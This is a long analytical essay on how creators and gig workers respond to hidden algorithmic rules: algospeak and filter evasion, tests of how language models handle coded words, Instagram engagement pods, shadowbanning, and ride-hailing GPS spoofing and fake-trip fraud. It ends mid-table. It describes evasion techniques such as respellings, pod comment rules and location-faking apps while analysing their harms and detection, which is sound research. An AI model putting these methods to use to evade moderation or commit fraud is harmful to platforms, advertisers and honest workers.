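To learn what creators might be afraid of, Zhao restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran them through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check a text before posting. Together, the tools flagged only 61 of the sample's 171 real alterations. Creators had not altered most of the words that the tools flagged. So the words that creators treat as dangerous are mostly not the ones the tools flag, and the makers of such tools have an interest in finding danger.

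Douyin says much of the fear is groundless. One of its vice presidents said the word restrictions apply only to e-commerce, and that a common substitute for "money" was a response to a rumour. Douyin also claims it can recognise sensitive words when people alter them. If both statements are true, creators gain nothing by altering words, whether or not the subject is permitted. They still do it, and Zhao concludes that algospeak depends on what users believe about moderation rather than on what platforms actually moderate. Zhao attributes this partly to a lack of trust.

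There is good evidence that creators alter words because of what they believe about moderation, but weaker evidence that the belief is mistaken, because Zhao had no record of which videos Douyin removed or showed to fewer people. A count of altered words can also miss the most strictly moderated subjects. Variations on Xi Jinping's name hardly appear in the dictionary, and Zhao suspects that creators avoid such subjects.

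Acting on a mistaken belief of this kind can also produce what looks like evidence for it. In August 2025, Americans protesting against immigration raids posted videos about a "music festival" in Los Angeles because they thought platforms were hiding news of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic told viewers there was no evidence that platforms were doing this. According to BBC News, he thinks people engaged with the videos because they enjoyed being in on the joke. The "festival" videos therefore did better than ordinary videos of the protests, and their success persuaded people that the censorship was real.

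The companies' own accounts are not entirely reliable, though. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying that it no longer used. Meta openly reduced the reach of political posts between 2023 and 2025. When Steen and colleagues searched TikTok for their 70 altered words, three searches returned a helpline or a reminder of the rules instead of videos. This shows that TikTok's search reacted to particular words, but not that TikTok removed posts containing them. A creator who had seen such a screen could reasonably conclude that TikTok kept a list of words.

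### Who bears the burden

Moderation software has particular trouble with words that a group uses about itself, such as reclaimed slurs. These are insults that members of the insulted group have adopted as a sign of pride or friendship, so the same word can be affectionate in one post and hateful in another. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well software tells the two uses apart. They took 300 social media posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. Chance and Chang compared those judgments with the output of four general language models, four systems built for moderation and an older scoring tool.

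None of the nine agreed reliably with the community. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that gave this answer every time would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only after Chance and Chang had added definitions to their instructions. Results were generally best for the slur against women and worst for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system agreed with the community less often than chance would predict. WildGuard, a moderation system, flagged every single reclaimed post as harmful. (Its makers designed it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so this was not quite its job.)

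Chance and Chang told another moderation system, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language does not break the rules. It then gave lower violation scores to both reclaimed and hateful posts. Its results improved because it had been flagging too much, but it was no better at telling the two apart.

This result calls for caution because the models are mostly old, the test concerned slurs rather than altered spellings, and the community members judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually cannot know. Still, if software misreads a group's ordinary speech more often, members of that group have more reason to disguise it. This matches what some of the TikTok creators reported. One said that people could use the most notorious racial slur in a derogatory way and nine times out of ten the video would stay up, while videos discussing the problem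 without the word came down. Another described algospeak as a way for marginalised people to talk about issues that "regular people" could already discuss. Only two of the 19 interviewees were Black or partly Black, however, so the interviews are better evidence about queer creators and sex educators than about race.

Large organisations adapt too. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's reports on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team now puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words. It avoids substitute words because these can be specific to one language or group, and Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages. Individual users, such as a teenager posting about being gay, have to guess what will work because they can't employ someone to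 work it out as a broadcaster can.

### When harmful communities do the same

Platforms have good reason to worry about disguised words. Some online communities present eating disorders as a way of life rather than an illness. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who agreed to post cruel comments to each other to encourage starvation. Instagram blocked searches for several of these communities' hashtags and put warnings on others. Users responded by changing the spelling, sometimes by one letter, and later by leaving out hashtags.

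In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues used 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 to study what followed the hashtag bans. Posts under the altered hashtags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). The university took this as a sign that the bans had backfired, as the title suggests. That may be right, but the most distressed users may also have been the most determined to keep posting. If so, the bans would have concentrated their posts under the new spellings without making anyone more distressed.

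Either way, an altered hashtag was a warning sign in that community, but it would be a poor one among sex educators or film narrators. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos involving teenagers on Douyin and its rival Kwai, and found coded terms in at least 11% of them. Zhao found altered words in 15% of film recaps. These figures don't support the idea that disguised words appear mostly in harmful videos. They also don't show that disguise is a sign of innocence, because they count different kinds of disguise, both are minimums, and film recaps probably contain more altered words than most videos. A filter that removed every video with a coded term would miss most of the potentially harmful teen videos and take down many film recaps.

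There is still reason to moderate such communities. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. People on all three expressed worries and looked for support, but weaker moderation on X allowed echo chambers to amplify encouragement of anorexia. A person who recruits others into starving themselves is attacking by any reasonable definition, whatever spelling they use, while someone asking for help in the same discussion is not, even though they may well use the same hashtag.

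Banning words seems a poor way to separate adaptation from attack. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which bans on terms produce new terms, and meaning then moves into images and sounds that text filters can't read. The Georgia Tech team suggested that Instagram leave the hashtags searchable but show links to support organisations first, and offer search terms related to recovery. That way, nobody needs to work out why a person typed the word. Someone who is ill may get help, and the links delay a researcher or a worried parent by only a few seconds.

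### What language models do with altered words

Older filters compared posts with a list of words, so a new spelling could get past them until somebody updated the list. Language models can often work out an unfamiliar spelling from the rest of the sentence. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,000 recent TikTok and Bluesky posts in which two trained annotators had marked every coded expression. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether a post contained coded language 78.5% of the time without special guidance, and 84.3% of the time when given a list of eleven ways people disguise meaning.

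GPT-5.4 did less well at identifying individual expressions. With the same list, it found 62% of the coded expressions, and the annotators had not marked about 29% of the expressions it flagged. Firoozfar and colleagues had selected posts likely to contain coded language, and about 45% of them did. The proportion would presumably be much lower on an ordinary feed, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

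More importantly, this tests whether a detector can find disguised language, not whether it can find harm. Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately left people's intentions out of their categories. They write that the way someone encodes a meaning doesn't reveal why they did it or whether it is harmful, and that this kind of detection cannot justify automatic enforcement. Much of what such a detector finds will be trivial. *“Newspaper Eat” Means “Not Tasty”* (2026) takes its title from a coded way to complain about food in a review, and reports that even strong models often miss coded language in Chinese online reviews.

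It is harder to tell whether models judge the meaning of a post or react to the disguise. Fillies and colleagues gave seven models 700 altered versions of 20 false statements about COVID-19. They asked each model to restore the original words and, separately, to say whether the statement was misinformation. The models handled simple respellings easily. With some heavier disguises, they still labeled statements as misinformation when they could no longer restore the original words. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a model can flag an odd pattern without understanding it.

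That is possible, but their experiment can't establish it. The unaltered words in a sentence may have been enough to identify the false claim, and all 20 statements were false. Testing whether a model reacts to strange spelling requires harmless statements that are also strangely spelled.

For *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 980 Chinese texts, some abusive and some not, and replaced characters with similar-looking combinations of symbols. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context could still identify the original 99% of the time. The researchers then tested twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the texts with and without the alterations.

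The alterations made the models miss harmful texts more often, by 6.1 percentage points, and wrongly flag other texts more often, by 4.7 points. Disguising words therefore does help abusive people, as platforms fear, but it may sometimes also cause the false flags that harmless creators are trying to avoid.

Wang and colleagues also varied which words they altered. Sometimes they changed only the words that mattered most for the judgment, such as an insult or the name of a group, and sometimes only the words around them. False flags rose by 5.1 points in the first case and 4.8 in the second. Since the models could still read the crucial words in the second case, the increase suggests that they were partly reacting to the odd writing itself. Another possible explanation is that the models missed context, because the surrounding words often show that an insult is being quoted or criticized.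 The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both may be.

Warning the models that a text might contain disguised characters helped only slightly. In one comparison, the share of correct judgments that stayed correct after the text was altered rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. Newer models will probably read altered characters better. Wang and colleagues still advise platforms not to treat unusual writing as a sign of harm, because dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography are also unusual.

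Software that recognizes altered words would not solve the creators' problem by itself. Several of the people Steen and colleagues interviewed had noticed TikTok starting to recognize their substitutes. One sex educator thought the software could now identify "seggs" as "sex" and would restrict it the same way. If so, TikTok had removed the workaround without fixing the mistake that led people to use it. A model that interprets "seggs" correctly must still distinguish a lesson about condoms from pornography, and creators began altering words because they thought the software did this badly.

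Overseers could use decoding more fairly by restoring the ordinary words first and then judging the post as if its author had written them. To check whether this worked, they could copy the design of Wang and colleagues. They would take posts that human reviewers had already found harmless, run each through the system in plain and altered spelling, and compare how often it flagged the two versions. If it flagged the altered versions more often, it would be penalising people for the disguise.

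## Creators who trade likes and comments in groups

An engagement pod is a group of creators who agree to like and comment on one another's posts. Members believe that a platform shows a post to more people if it quickly attracts engagement (likes, comments and shares). Instagram gave them some reason to think so in early 2016, when it announced that it would order users' feeds by what it believed they would "care about the most".

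Many pods run on the messaging service Telegram. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar studied nine of them in *Influencer Cartels* (2024). Before submitting a link to an Instagram post, a member normally had to like the last five posts submitted by other members and write a meaningful comment on each, and software enforced the rule. Each post therefore collected comments from the next five people in the queue. Instagram gives more exposure to posts with more engagement, and it is more likely to show people a post if someone they follow has commented on it. If the five commenters have 10,000 followers each, the post could reach up to 50,000 new people.

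### How creators work out what gets them seen

*Playing the visibility game* (Cotter, 2019) draws on what influencers said to each other about Instagram's algorithms in closed Facebook groups between September 2017 and January 2018. Members had from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand Instagram followers. They regarded studying the algorithm as part of the job, and some ran tests comparing two strategies.

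The influencers agreed that engagement brought visibility but disagreed about how to get it. Some thought Instagram's software could detect real relationships, so they saw answering comments and making friends as the best way to look well connected. Others thought the software was easy to fool and favoured pods, groups that trade likes and comments. Pods often set a minimum number of words for each comment so that it would pass as real. One influencer compared using pods to hiring a nanny, arguing that nobody should have to spend half the day on Instagram. Another said that many bans on several accounts had taught them how much podding they could do before Instagram flagged an account.

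Cotter dislikes the phrase "gaming the system" because it blames users and leaves out the company that designed the system. She prefers to say that influencers play a game whose rules Instagram sets, and argues that they follow the rules, though not always their spirit. This was a reasonable view of pods at the time, because the trade publication Digiday had reported that nothing in Instagram's terms of service forbade them. It is much less convincing when applied to someone who opens a new account after each ban and carries on.

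On YouTube, creators pooled information in a similar way. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) interviewed ten British beauty and lifestyle vloggers and nine people who worked in the industry around them, and followed more than 30 vloggers online from 2015 to 2018. Bishop uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories about ranking that creators develop and share with each other. One vlogger described asking others whether they were having a terrible week too. This is a sensible way to judge whether a bad week came from a change at YouTube, which would probably affect other channels too, or from the vlogger's own videos.

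Vloggers also gathered evidence from their audiences. Many suspected that YouTube had begun to filter the inbox where subscribers find new videos, so one polled her Instagram followers on whether her latest video had appeared there. Another asked subscribers for pictures of their inboxes and got 41 images, many of them irrelevant. Bishop thinks the pictures contained evidence of the change, though YouTube did not confirm it. Gossip also influenced what vloggers made. One successful vlogger started making beauty videos because she had heard that they did well, although she had many other interests. The best-informed groups often admitted only creators who were already successful, so newcomers had to guess more.

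### Workers organising, or a cartel

Creators can pool engagement as well as information, by trading likes and comments in groups called pods. O'Meara (2019), in *Weapons of the Chic*, interprets pods as grassroots resistance to the working conditions that platforms impose. O'Meara explains the reasoning in an essay on automated engagement for Notes from Below. Instagram doesn't pay influencers, but advertisers use its metrics to decide which of them to hire. Influencers spend much of the working day liking and commenting, which gives Instagram valuable data, and a bot that does this for them shortens their day.

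Pods differ from organised labour in several ways. A pod adds to its members' work, since they have to write more comments than before. It also doesn't fully reject Instagram's metrics. For a dissertation, *Influencer Engagement Pods and the Struggle Over Measure in Instagram Platform Labour*, O'Meara interviewed 16 influencers who had experience of pods, and concluded that pods express both a challenge and a commitment to those metrics. And while a union can win higher pay without taking it from other workers, places near the top of a feed are limited, so a pod's gains come partly from creators who aren't in one. The economists Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar call pods cartels.

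In a 2019 paper, Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund examined three cases in which Google, Facebook and Instagram punished groups of users for gaming their algorithms. They found that the line between clever promotion and cheating was vague, moved often and largely followed the companies' commercial interests, yet the companies described it in moral terms. According to AdExchanger's *Why Google, Facebook And Instagram Are Being Hypocritical*, the companies called approved tactics "organic" or "authentic" and forbidden ones "unnatural", and described the people who used forbidden tactics as schemers or offenders. Petre and colleagues call this "platform paternalism", because a company with money at stake presents itself as a neutral guardian of everyone's interests.

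Petre's best example is from 2017. In May, Facebook told publishers to replace misleading headlines with a call to action. In December it announced a crackdown on "engagement bait", which included using a call to action to goad people into reacting. A publisher who had followed the May advice could hardly have guessed in December which calls to action now broke the rules, though Facebook might answer that inviting people to read an article is different from begging them for likes. Petre also argues that such rules push creators towards buying promotion from the platform.

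But a commercial motive doesn't make a rule wrong. Banks profit from rules against forged cheques, and those rules also protect their customers. According to Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices*, Petre accepts that platforms have to draw a line somewhere and wants creators to have a say in where it goes. The main argument against pods is that they deceive audiences and advertisers. Platforms make this argument, and so did some of the influencers in Cotter's groups, who said that colleagues with fake engagement were defrauding the brands that paid them.

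Pods can mislead audiences. A blogger told Digiday that they often focus on sponsored posts, so if a watch company has paid for a picture of an outfit, the members comment on how much they love the watch. Readers will probably assume that the commenters like the watch, but they are commenting to repay a favour.

### What advertisers get for their money

Advertisers often pay smaller influencers according to past engagement, so a pod can help its members charge more. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar tested how much of this engagement was worth paying for. The nine pods they studied covered 220,893 posts by 21,068 Instagram users. Six were general pods, open to any subject, and three were topic pods, for fitness and health, fashion and beauty, or travel and food. The researchers assumed that a comment is worth more to an advertiser if the commenter shares the influencer's interests. For example, a company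 selling vegan burgers wants to reach vegans.

To measure shared interests, the researchers used a language model to convert each account's hashtags into numbers, then calculated how similar pairs of accounts were. For influencers in general pods, the average similarity to an ordinary commenter was 0.574. A random Instagram user scored 0.071 lower and a pod commenter 0.058 lower, so the pod commenter was only about 18% of the way from the random user to the ordinary commenter. In topic pods, the random user scored 0.076 lower than an ordinary commenter and the pod commenter only 0.023 lower, which put the pod commenter about 70% of the way.

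Across the different samples and measures, an advertiser who paid the normal price for pod engagement got 3–18% of the value they paid for from general pods and 60–85% from topic pods. These percentages depend on the assumption that value rises in proportion to similarity. They may overstate the value of topic pods, because a vegan cook who comments out of obligation may have no interest in the burger.

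The platforms' complaint is therefore largely right about general pods, where the advertiser pays for an audience that mostly isn't there. It is weaker for topic pods, which may even do some good. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar point out that creators normally comment on each other's work too little, because the benefit goes to somebody else, and a pod rewards them for doing it. A travel photographer whose pod brings in other travel photographers is still gaming Instagram's measure, but also helps Instagram show people pictures they care about. By that standard, a topic pod is closer to an adaptation and a general pod to an attack, though both use the same queue and software.

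Advertisers could remove much of the incentive by paying for results. In 2020 only 19% of firms that used influencers said they tracked sales, and the figure was about 29% in more recent industry data. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar also suggest that platforms report engagement weighted by how well the commenters match the creator, which would make general pods less valuable.

### Why pods are hard to detect

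Four Instagram posts could each receive 200 comments within ten minutes for different reasons. Members of a pod comment on the first. A singer's fan club comments on the second after an alert that she has posted. Supporters of a threatened library comment on the third because campaigners emailed them a link, and the owner of the fourth buys the comments. Sellers are easy to find. *DarkGram* (2024) identified 3,342 posts in 68 Telegram channels that advertised likes, follows and comments for 57 platforms.

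Fans, campaigners, comment sellers and pods all coordinate, so coordination alone doesn't distinguish them. Platforms have caught fake accounts by looking for groups that act almost simultaneously, but this works less well against pods, whose members are real people with ordinary activity mixed in. The commenters' behaviour elsewhere may distinguish them better. Fans comment on a singer's posts and get nothing back, campaigners stick to one cause, and sellers comment for unrelated customers. Pod members comment on whoever is next in the queue and receive comments in return. But friends return comments too, and a small pod devoted to one topic may look just like a group of friends who share a hobby.

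Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) made the first large measurement of pods in *The Pod People*. They collected 1.8 million Instagram posts that users had submitted to pods on Telegram. The 432 pods they analysed had a median of 156 members, and the largest had 17,301. They trained software to distinguish pod posts from posts by randomly chosen accounts with similar levels of engagement.

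The software did best on pods that required comments as well as likes. Given one post from such a pod and one ordinary post, it would rank the pod post as more suspicious about 94% of the time, compared with 91% for pods that required only likes. The most useful clue was generic praise, such as "great", "nice" and "love", because strangers who have to comment often have little to say. The software tended to miss pod posts without such praise, and it wrongly flagged ordinary posts that had a lot of it.

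At the setting Weerasinghe and colleagues reported, the software caught 87% of posts from comment pods and wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary posts. If one in a hundred Instagram posts had been through a pod, about 94% of the software's flags would be wrong. They didn't test it on fan clubs or protest campaigns, which might well cause more false positives than the random accounts did. A language model can now write a relevant comment on almost any photograph, so generic praise is probably a weaker sign of a pod than it was in 2020.

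Pods seem to work. Weerasinghe and colleagues compared users' posts before they first used a pod with later posts that, according to the software, had not been through one. Comments at least doubled for 70% of users, with an average fivefold rise. The study was observational, and people may start working harder on their accounts at the same time as they join a pod. The software may also have missed some pod posts among the later ones.

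Both research teams read the pods' own Telegram channels, where members submit their links, and this gave them better evidence than any pattern of comments. An overseer could do the same, since Weerasinghe and colleagues found many pods through Google. This wouldn't expose small private groups, but those are the most likely to consist of friends.

The rules have become stricter since Digiday's early report. In 2018 Facebook removed ten large Instagram pods from its own site, and Instagram now treats pods as a violation of its policies, according to Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission introduced a rule in 2024 against buying and selling fake signs of influence, such as followers or views. The rule doesn't directly cover pods, whose members trade comments rather than buy them. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar want regulators to extend the rules to pods. A careless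 ban on returning favours would also cover friends who like each other's pictures, but regulators could limit it to members who promise engagement before they know whose posts they will be asked to engage with.

### The dispute over shadowbans

Some influencers in the groups Cotter studied reported that Instagram had shadowbanned them for commenting or liking too quickly. Others thought shadowbans didn't exist and the posts were simply doing badly. Those who feared a shadowban varied their hashtags to avoid one, without knowing whether this helped.

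Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, sided with the doubters in 2020, saying "Shadowbanning is not a thing" (quoted in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*). Part of the disagreement is about what the word means. EastMojo's *What is shadowbanning* (2022) explains that platforms generally deny shadowbanning in its original 2001 sense, but most admit to reducing the visibility of some content. Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022) notes that YouTube and Facebook have been the most open about this and call it their policy on "borderline content".

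Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls the effect of such denials "black box gaslighting". People assume that a company knows its own algorithm best, so when it contradicts what they have seen, they begin to doubt themselves, and their criticism loses credibility with others. One of Bishop's vloggers complained that YouTube insisted a problem didn't exist even when creators sent screenshots. "Gaslighting" suggests deliberate deception, which is hard to show from outside. A spokesperson may believe the denial, and engineers don't always know why a particular post did badly, but the effect on users is the same whether or not the denial is sincere.

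Creators' observations vary in quality. A fall in views has many possible causes, including dull videos, and nobody outside a platform can rerun a post to see how many people it would have reached without a penalty. Some other observations are easy to repeat. Duffy and Meisner describe one in *Platform governance at the margins*. The comedian Ziggi Tyler discovered that a TikTok tool linked to its marketplace for creators was blocking the term "Black", including in "Black Lives Matter", and TikTok apologised. Anyone with access to the tool could have typed the same words and seen the same result.

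Secrecy also defeats the purpose of a penalty, because users can't correct behaviour if they don't know that the platform objects to it. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that people subject to power have a right to an explanation, partly so that they can follow the rules. If Instagram quietly demotes a creator for using a pod, the creator sees only that fewer people are seeing their posts, and may well join a second pod.

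## Ride-hailing drivers accused of faking their location

Like online creators, ride-hailing drivers depend on hidden rankings, but they can also falsify their physical location. Companies use the location of each driver's phone to determine who is nearest to a customer, estimate the pickup time and often set the fare, so they treat false location data as fraud. They accuse both drivers who shift their position on the map slightly so that they can wait somewhere dry and gangs that invent entire trips. They can also accuse drivers who changed nothing but whose phones reported the wrong location.

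The best evidence on the first two groups comes from Indonesia, where Gojek and its Singaporean rival Grab dominate the market. Their drivers carry passengers on motorcycles and deliver meals and parcels. The drivers have never known exactly how the companies share out orders. In The Jakarta Post's *Platform workers need more than algorithmic transparency* (2026), a researcher recalls that as early as 2015 drivers were speculating about why some shifts were busier and whether accepting orders quickly helped. One driver told her in 2021 that drivers could not risk long breaks or cancelled orders.

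### Waiting near the restaurant

At a McDonald's on one of Jakarta's main roads, a dozen or so delivery drivers would edge towards the centre of the car park, hoping that the delivery app would register how close they were and give them the next order. Even more drivers sat under shelters nearby and used unofficial apps to make it look as if they were in the middle of the car park. Rida Qadri describes the scene in *Delivery Drivers Are Using Grey Market Apps to Make Their Jobs Suck Less* (2021), a Vice article based partly on her doctoral research at MIT.

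Drivers call these apps *tuyul*, after a childlike spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals money for its master. Many tuyul apps don't falsify anything. Cory Doctorow's newsletter Pluralistic (2021) mentions some that enlarge the text for older drivers and others that show a job's details before a driver accepts it, which helps drivers avoid penalties for changing their minds. But the location apps are the most popular, and Qadri found some with more than 500,000 downloads. Downloads can outnumber users, since a driver may download a new app each time Gojek blocks the last one.

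The trade in tuyul apps grew out of technical support. After Gojek launched its app in 2015, drivers who were good with phones began helping colleagues with its faults, and people came to call them "IT of the Road". Developers now sell tuyul apps for a single payment or a monthly fee that includes help and updates. Gojek says modified apps don't work as advertised and put users' security at risk. Qadri's reporting partly supports this. Buyers can't check whether an app works before they buy it, and developers have an interest in exaggerating.

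Doctorow defends the location apps by arguing that Gojek's rule works badly. Giving jobs to drivers near the pickup point produces huge crowds of motorcycles around train stations, and a driver who waits round the corner makes the crowd smaller. The customer's extra wait depends on how far away the driver really is. At 20 kilometres an hour, a motorcycle covers 100 metres in 18 seconds, so a customer will hardly notice that the driver was sheltering across the road. A driver coming from home three kilometres away would take nine minutes, which the customer will notice.

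Other drivers have more to complain about. Suppose 12 drivers are standing in the rain in the car park, and each is equally likely to get the next order. If 18 drivers under the shelter use an app to appear in the car park on the map, each driver's chance falls from one in 12 to one in 30. The app creates no new orders, so the drivers under the shelter gain at the expense of those in the rain. If the other 12 buy the app too, all 30 can stay dry and have an equal chance of an order, but they are all paying a developer for it. Gojek could have achieved the same thing by treating every driver within a few hundred metres as equally close.

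Apps that fake a driver's location can also make a resting driver appear to be at work. Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022) reports that Gojek's software penalised inactivity even when a driver had covid, and that drivers used false locations to avoid such penalties. A Gojek executive replied that the company provided health insurance and sick pay. Sick pay would weaken the excuse for faking a location, though not entirely if a week off sick still led to fewer orders later.

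### Account therapy and borrowed accounts

Mustika and Savirani's *‘Ghost Accounts,’ ‘Joki Accounts’ and ‘Account Therapy’* describes most fully what drivers consider acceptable. The two researchers interviewed Gojek drivers in Yogyakarta, a university city on Java, held group discussions and talked to drivers during rides. Mustika also joined an open Telegram group where more than 28,000 members shared tips and tuyul apps.

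The drivers sorted accounts by how many orders they attracted. A *gacor* account got plenty, an *anyep* ("cold") account got few, and a *gagu* ("mute") account got hardly any. Much of a driver's income depended on the number of orders, because Gojek gave one point for a ride, two for a food delivery and three for a parcel, and paid a bonus to drivers who collected enough points. Gojek had also cut its rate per kilometre, which made the bonus more important. Like Rahman's freelancers, drivers often couldn't explain why things had changed for them. One had good ratings and never refused an order, but his account still went cold from time to time. A woman whose account went cold during the pandemic guessed that Gojek was favouring men.

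Some drivers tried to fix a bad account through what they called "account therapy". Kejo, a driver in Jakarta, did it himself because his account brought him mostly food deliveries, which he found hard to keep up with in the rainy season. The app seemed to learn from the jobs he accepted, so he refused food orders and took only passengers. According to the Pulitzer Center report, he went a week without any work before the orders changed. Other drivers hired a therapist, an experienced colleague who took the phone for a week, accepted orders on it and freed up its memory. One therapist in Yogyakarta charged 250,000 rupiah (about $18) plus a share of the week's earnings.

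Nobody has tested whether therapy works. Kejo's theory is plausible, since his refusals gave the software information about which jobs he wanted. Paid therapy is harder to judge, because drivers pay for it when their accounts are at their worst, and some of those accounts would have recovered anyway. Kejo's version is clearly an adaptation. He wanted to carry passengers, which Gojek exists to arrange, and he bore any losses from the experiment himself. A hired therapist also completes real orders, but the customer gets a different driver from the one shown in the app.

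The same problem arises with *joki* accounts, second accounts that drivers borrow, rent or buy although Gojek permits only one per driver. A father of three told Mustika and Savirani that he kept two accounts open and switched one off whenever the other received an order. By working from dawn until ten at night, he could earn 700,000 rupiah ($50) a day, almost double his normal income. A woman they call Ms S also used two accounts during the pandemic, so she received two of the flat 65,000 rupiah bonuses that Gojek was paying drivers for working from eight to five. Her husband had no steady income, and she said one bonus was not enough to feed the family.

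Gojek presumably meant to pay each driver once, though it is easy to sympathise with Ms S. Renting out accounts is more worrying. Owners in Yogyakarta charged about 600,000 rupiah a month, including Gojek's green jacket and helmet. Their tenants were often students, or people without the local identity card that Gojek required. Most of them probably just wanted to earn a living, but passengers getting on a motorcycle have good reason to want the company to know who is driving it. Gojek introduced face recognition to stop this. Some drivers found ways round it, while one man was left with three accounts he could no longer use.

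Drivers did set themselves moral limits. They thought therapy was less objectionable and less risky than location apps. Some asked friends to book rides with them to improve their figures. Such a booking can reach the wrong driver and damage that driver's record, and drivers who had experienced this despised the practice. Ms W, who drove on her husband's account at weekends, told customers that a woman would be picking them up. A driver in Jakarta refused to use a location app because it would mean lying to customers.

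People naturally describe their own conduct kindly to interviewers. The father of three who needed a second account to support his family also traded in accounts, and said that selling one could earn as much as 28 good days of driving. Mustika and Savirani interpret most of these practices as "everyday resistance" but accept that resistance, survival and opportunism overlap. They exclude from that interpretation a man whom police detained with 41 Gojek accounts, 40 phones and more than 8,000 SIM cards.

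### Fictitious trips

Organised fraudsters control both the driver and the customer accounts, so they don't need a better place in the queue. They book rides with themselves, pretend to complete them, and collect the bonuses that companies pay to busy drivers. South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?* describes eight people whom police arrested in Central Java in about 2018. They had used 53 fake driver accounts and 213 phones to place false orders on Grab every day, and had made at least 6 billion rupiah ($418,000). An equal share would be 750 million rupiah each. Kejo, who earned at most 300,000 rupiah a day in 2022, would have needed 2,500 of his best days to earn that much.

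Grab lost the money in this case, but other drivers can also lose money when they receive false orders. Ignasius Yoesrandewanto, who rode a scooter for Gojek, was waiting at a Jakarta railway station when he received a request to deliver a locomotive. He cancelled it at once. He was getting two or three false orders a day, and every cancellation counted against him. To earn the top daily bonus of 200,000 rupiah, a Gojek driver had to complete at least 60% of bookings. With ten bookings, three of them false, he could turn down only one real job. Grab required drivers to cancel fewer than 10%, so cancelling two false orders out of 20 bookings was enough to lose the bonus.

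In a survey by INDEF, an economic research institute in Jakarta, more than 80% of drivers said they received false orders every week, and one in three said they saw them every day. Grab estimated that up to 20% of rides in Southeast Asia were fake. INDEF also found that 61% of drivers knew a colleague who had committed fraud, but this is weak evidence of how many drivers cheat, since many drivers may know the same cheat. Drivers helped each other cope with false orders. *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (Qadri, 2023) describes visits to 30 driver communities in Jakarta in 2019 and 2020. At one roadside shelter, Qadri watched an older driver teach another how to recognise a false order.

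Elsewhere, drivers have used false locations to take money directly from passengers. Uber told customers in Lagos that certain drivers were using a fake GPS app and that passengers had paid inaccurate fares because of it. In 2024, US federal prosecutors charged two men with selling hacked phones and location apps to more than 800 drivers over six years, a scheme that allegedly brought in $40 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Screwber and Fake GPS* (2024). The Rideshare Guy's *Feds Crack Down on Uber Fraud Scheme, “Screwber” Masterminds Charged* explains that one of the apps let drivers accept rides at peak prices ahead of drivers who were closer. The passengers in those rides were real and reached their destinations, but they paid high fares and probably waited longer for a car.

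Drivers can lose out to each other, most clearly at American airports, where waiting drivers join a virtual queue and the first to arrive gets the next passenger. Gojek could have tried a similar, fairer arrangement at the McDonald's, but drivers can fake their way into a queue too. RNT Foundation's *GPS Spoofing A Growing Problem for Uber* (2018) reproduces a complaint that drivers were reaching the airport and finding dozens or even hundreds of others ahead of them, many of whom were somewhere else. Uber removed a couple of dozen drivers for doing this at Los Angeles airport, and told LAist that the crackdown could shorten waiting times. Honest drivers in the queue therefore have good reason to want strict location checks.

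### What a location detector sees

A phone calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. A signal that travels an extra 60 metres because it bounced off an office tower arrives a fifth of a microsecond late, and the calculated position can be wrong by tens of metres. Tunnels block the signals. When signals are missing, phones estimate their position from nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, which can be even less accurate. Techweez (2017) points out that many people have seen their phone place them on the wrong side of the street.

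The company receives a list of positions and times. If two readings taken four seconds apart are 400 metres apart, a motorcycle would have had to travel at 360 kilometres an hour. The driver may have switched on an app that fakes the location, or the phone may have corrected its position after leaving a tunnel. A position that doesn't change for an hour may be false, or the phone may have lost its signal and kept reporting its last recorded position. A fictitious trip may look more normal than either of these, because software can draw a smooth route at a believable speed, while a real journey between tall buildings produces a jagged line. A detector that looks only for impossible movements could therefore flag honest drivers and miss a gang that invents whole trips.

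Companies can also check whether a phone contains software that supplies false positions. Finding it is better evidence than a wrong position alone, which tall buildings can also cause, but it doesn't show why the driver installed the software. The app that drivers misused in Lagos was made to help developers test their own products. A check for modified versions of the company's app may also catch someone who only wanted larger text.

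What happened to the customer is usually more informative than the driver's position.

| | What the location log may show | What else the company could check | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone error | A sudden jump, or no movement at all | Whether other phones go wrong in the same place, and whether customers arrived | The driver, if the company acts on the error |
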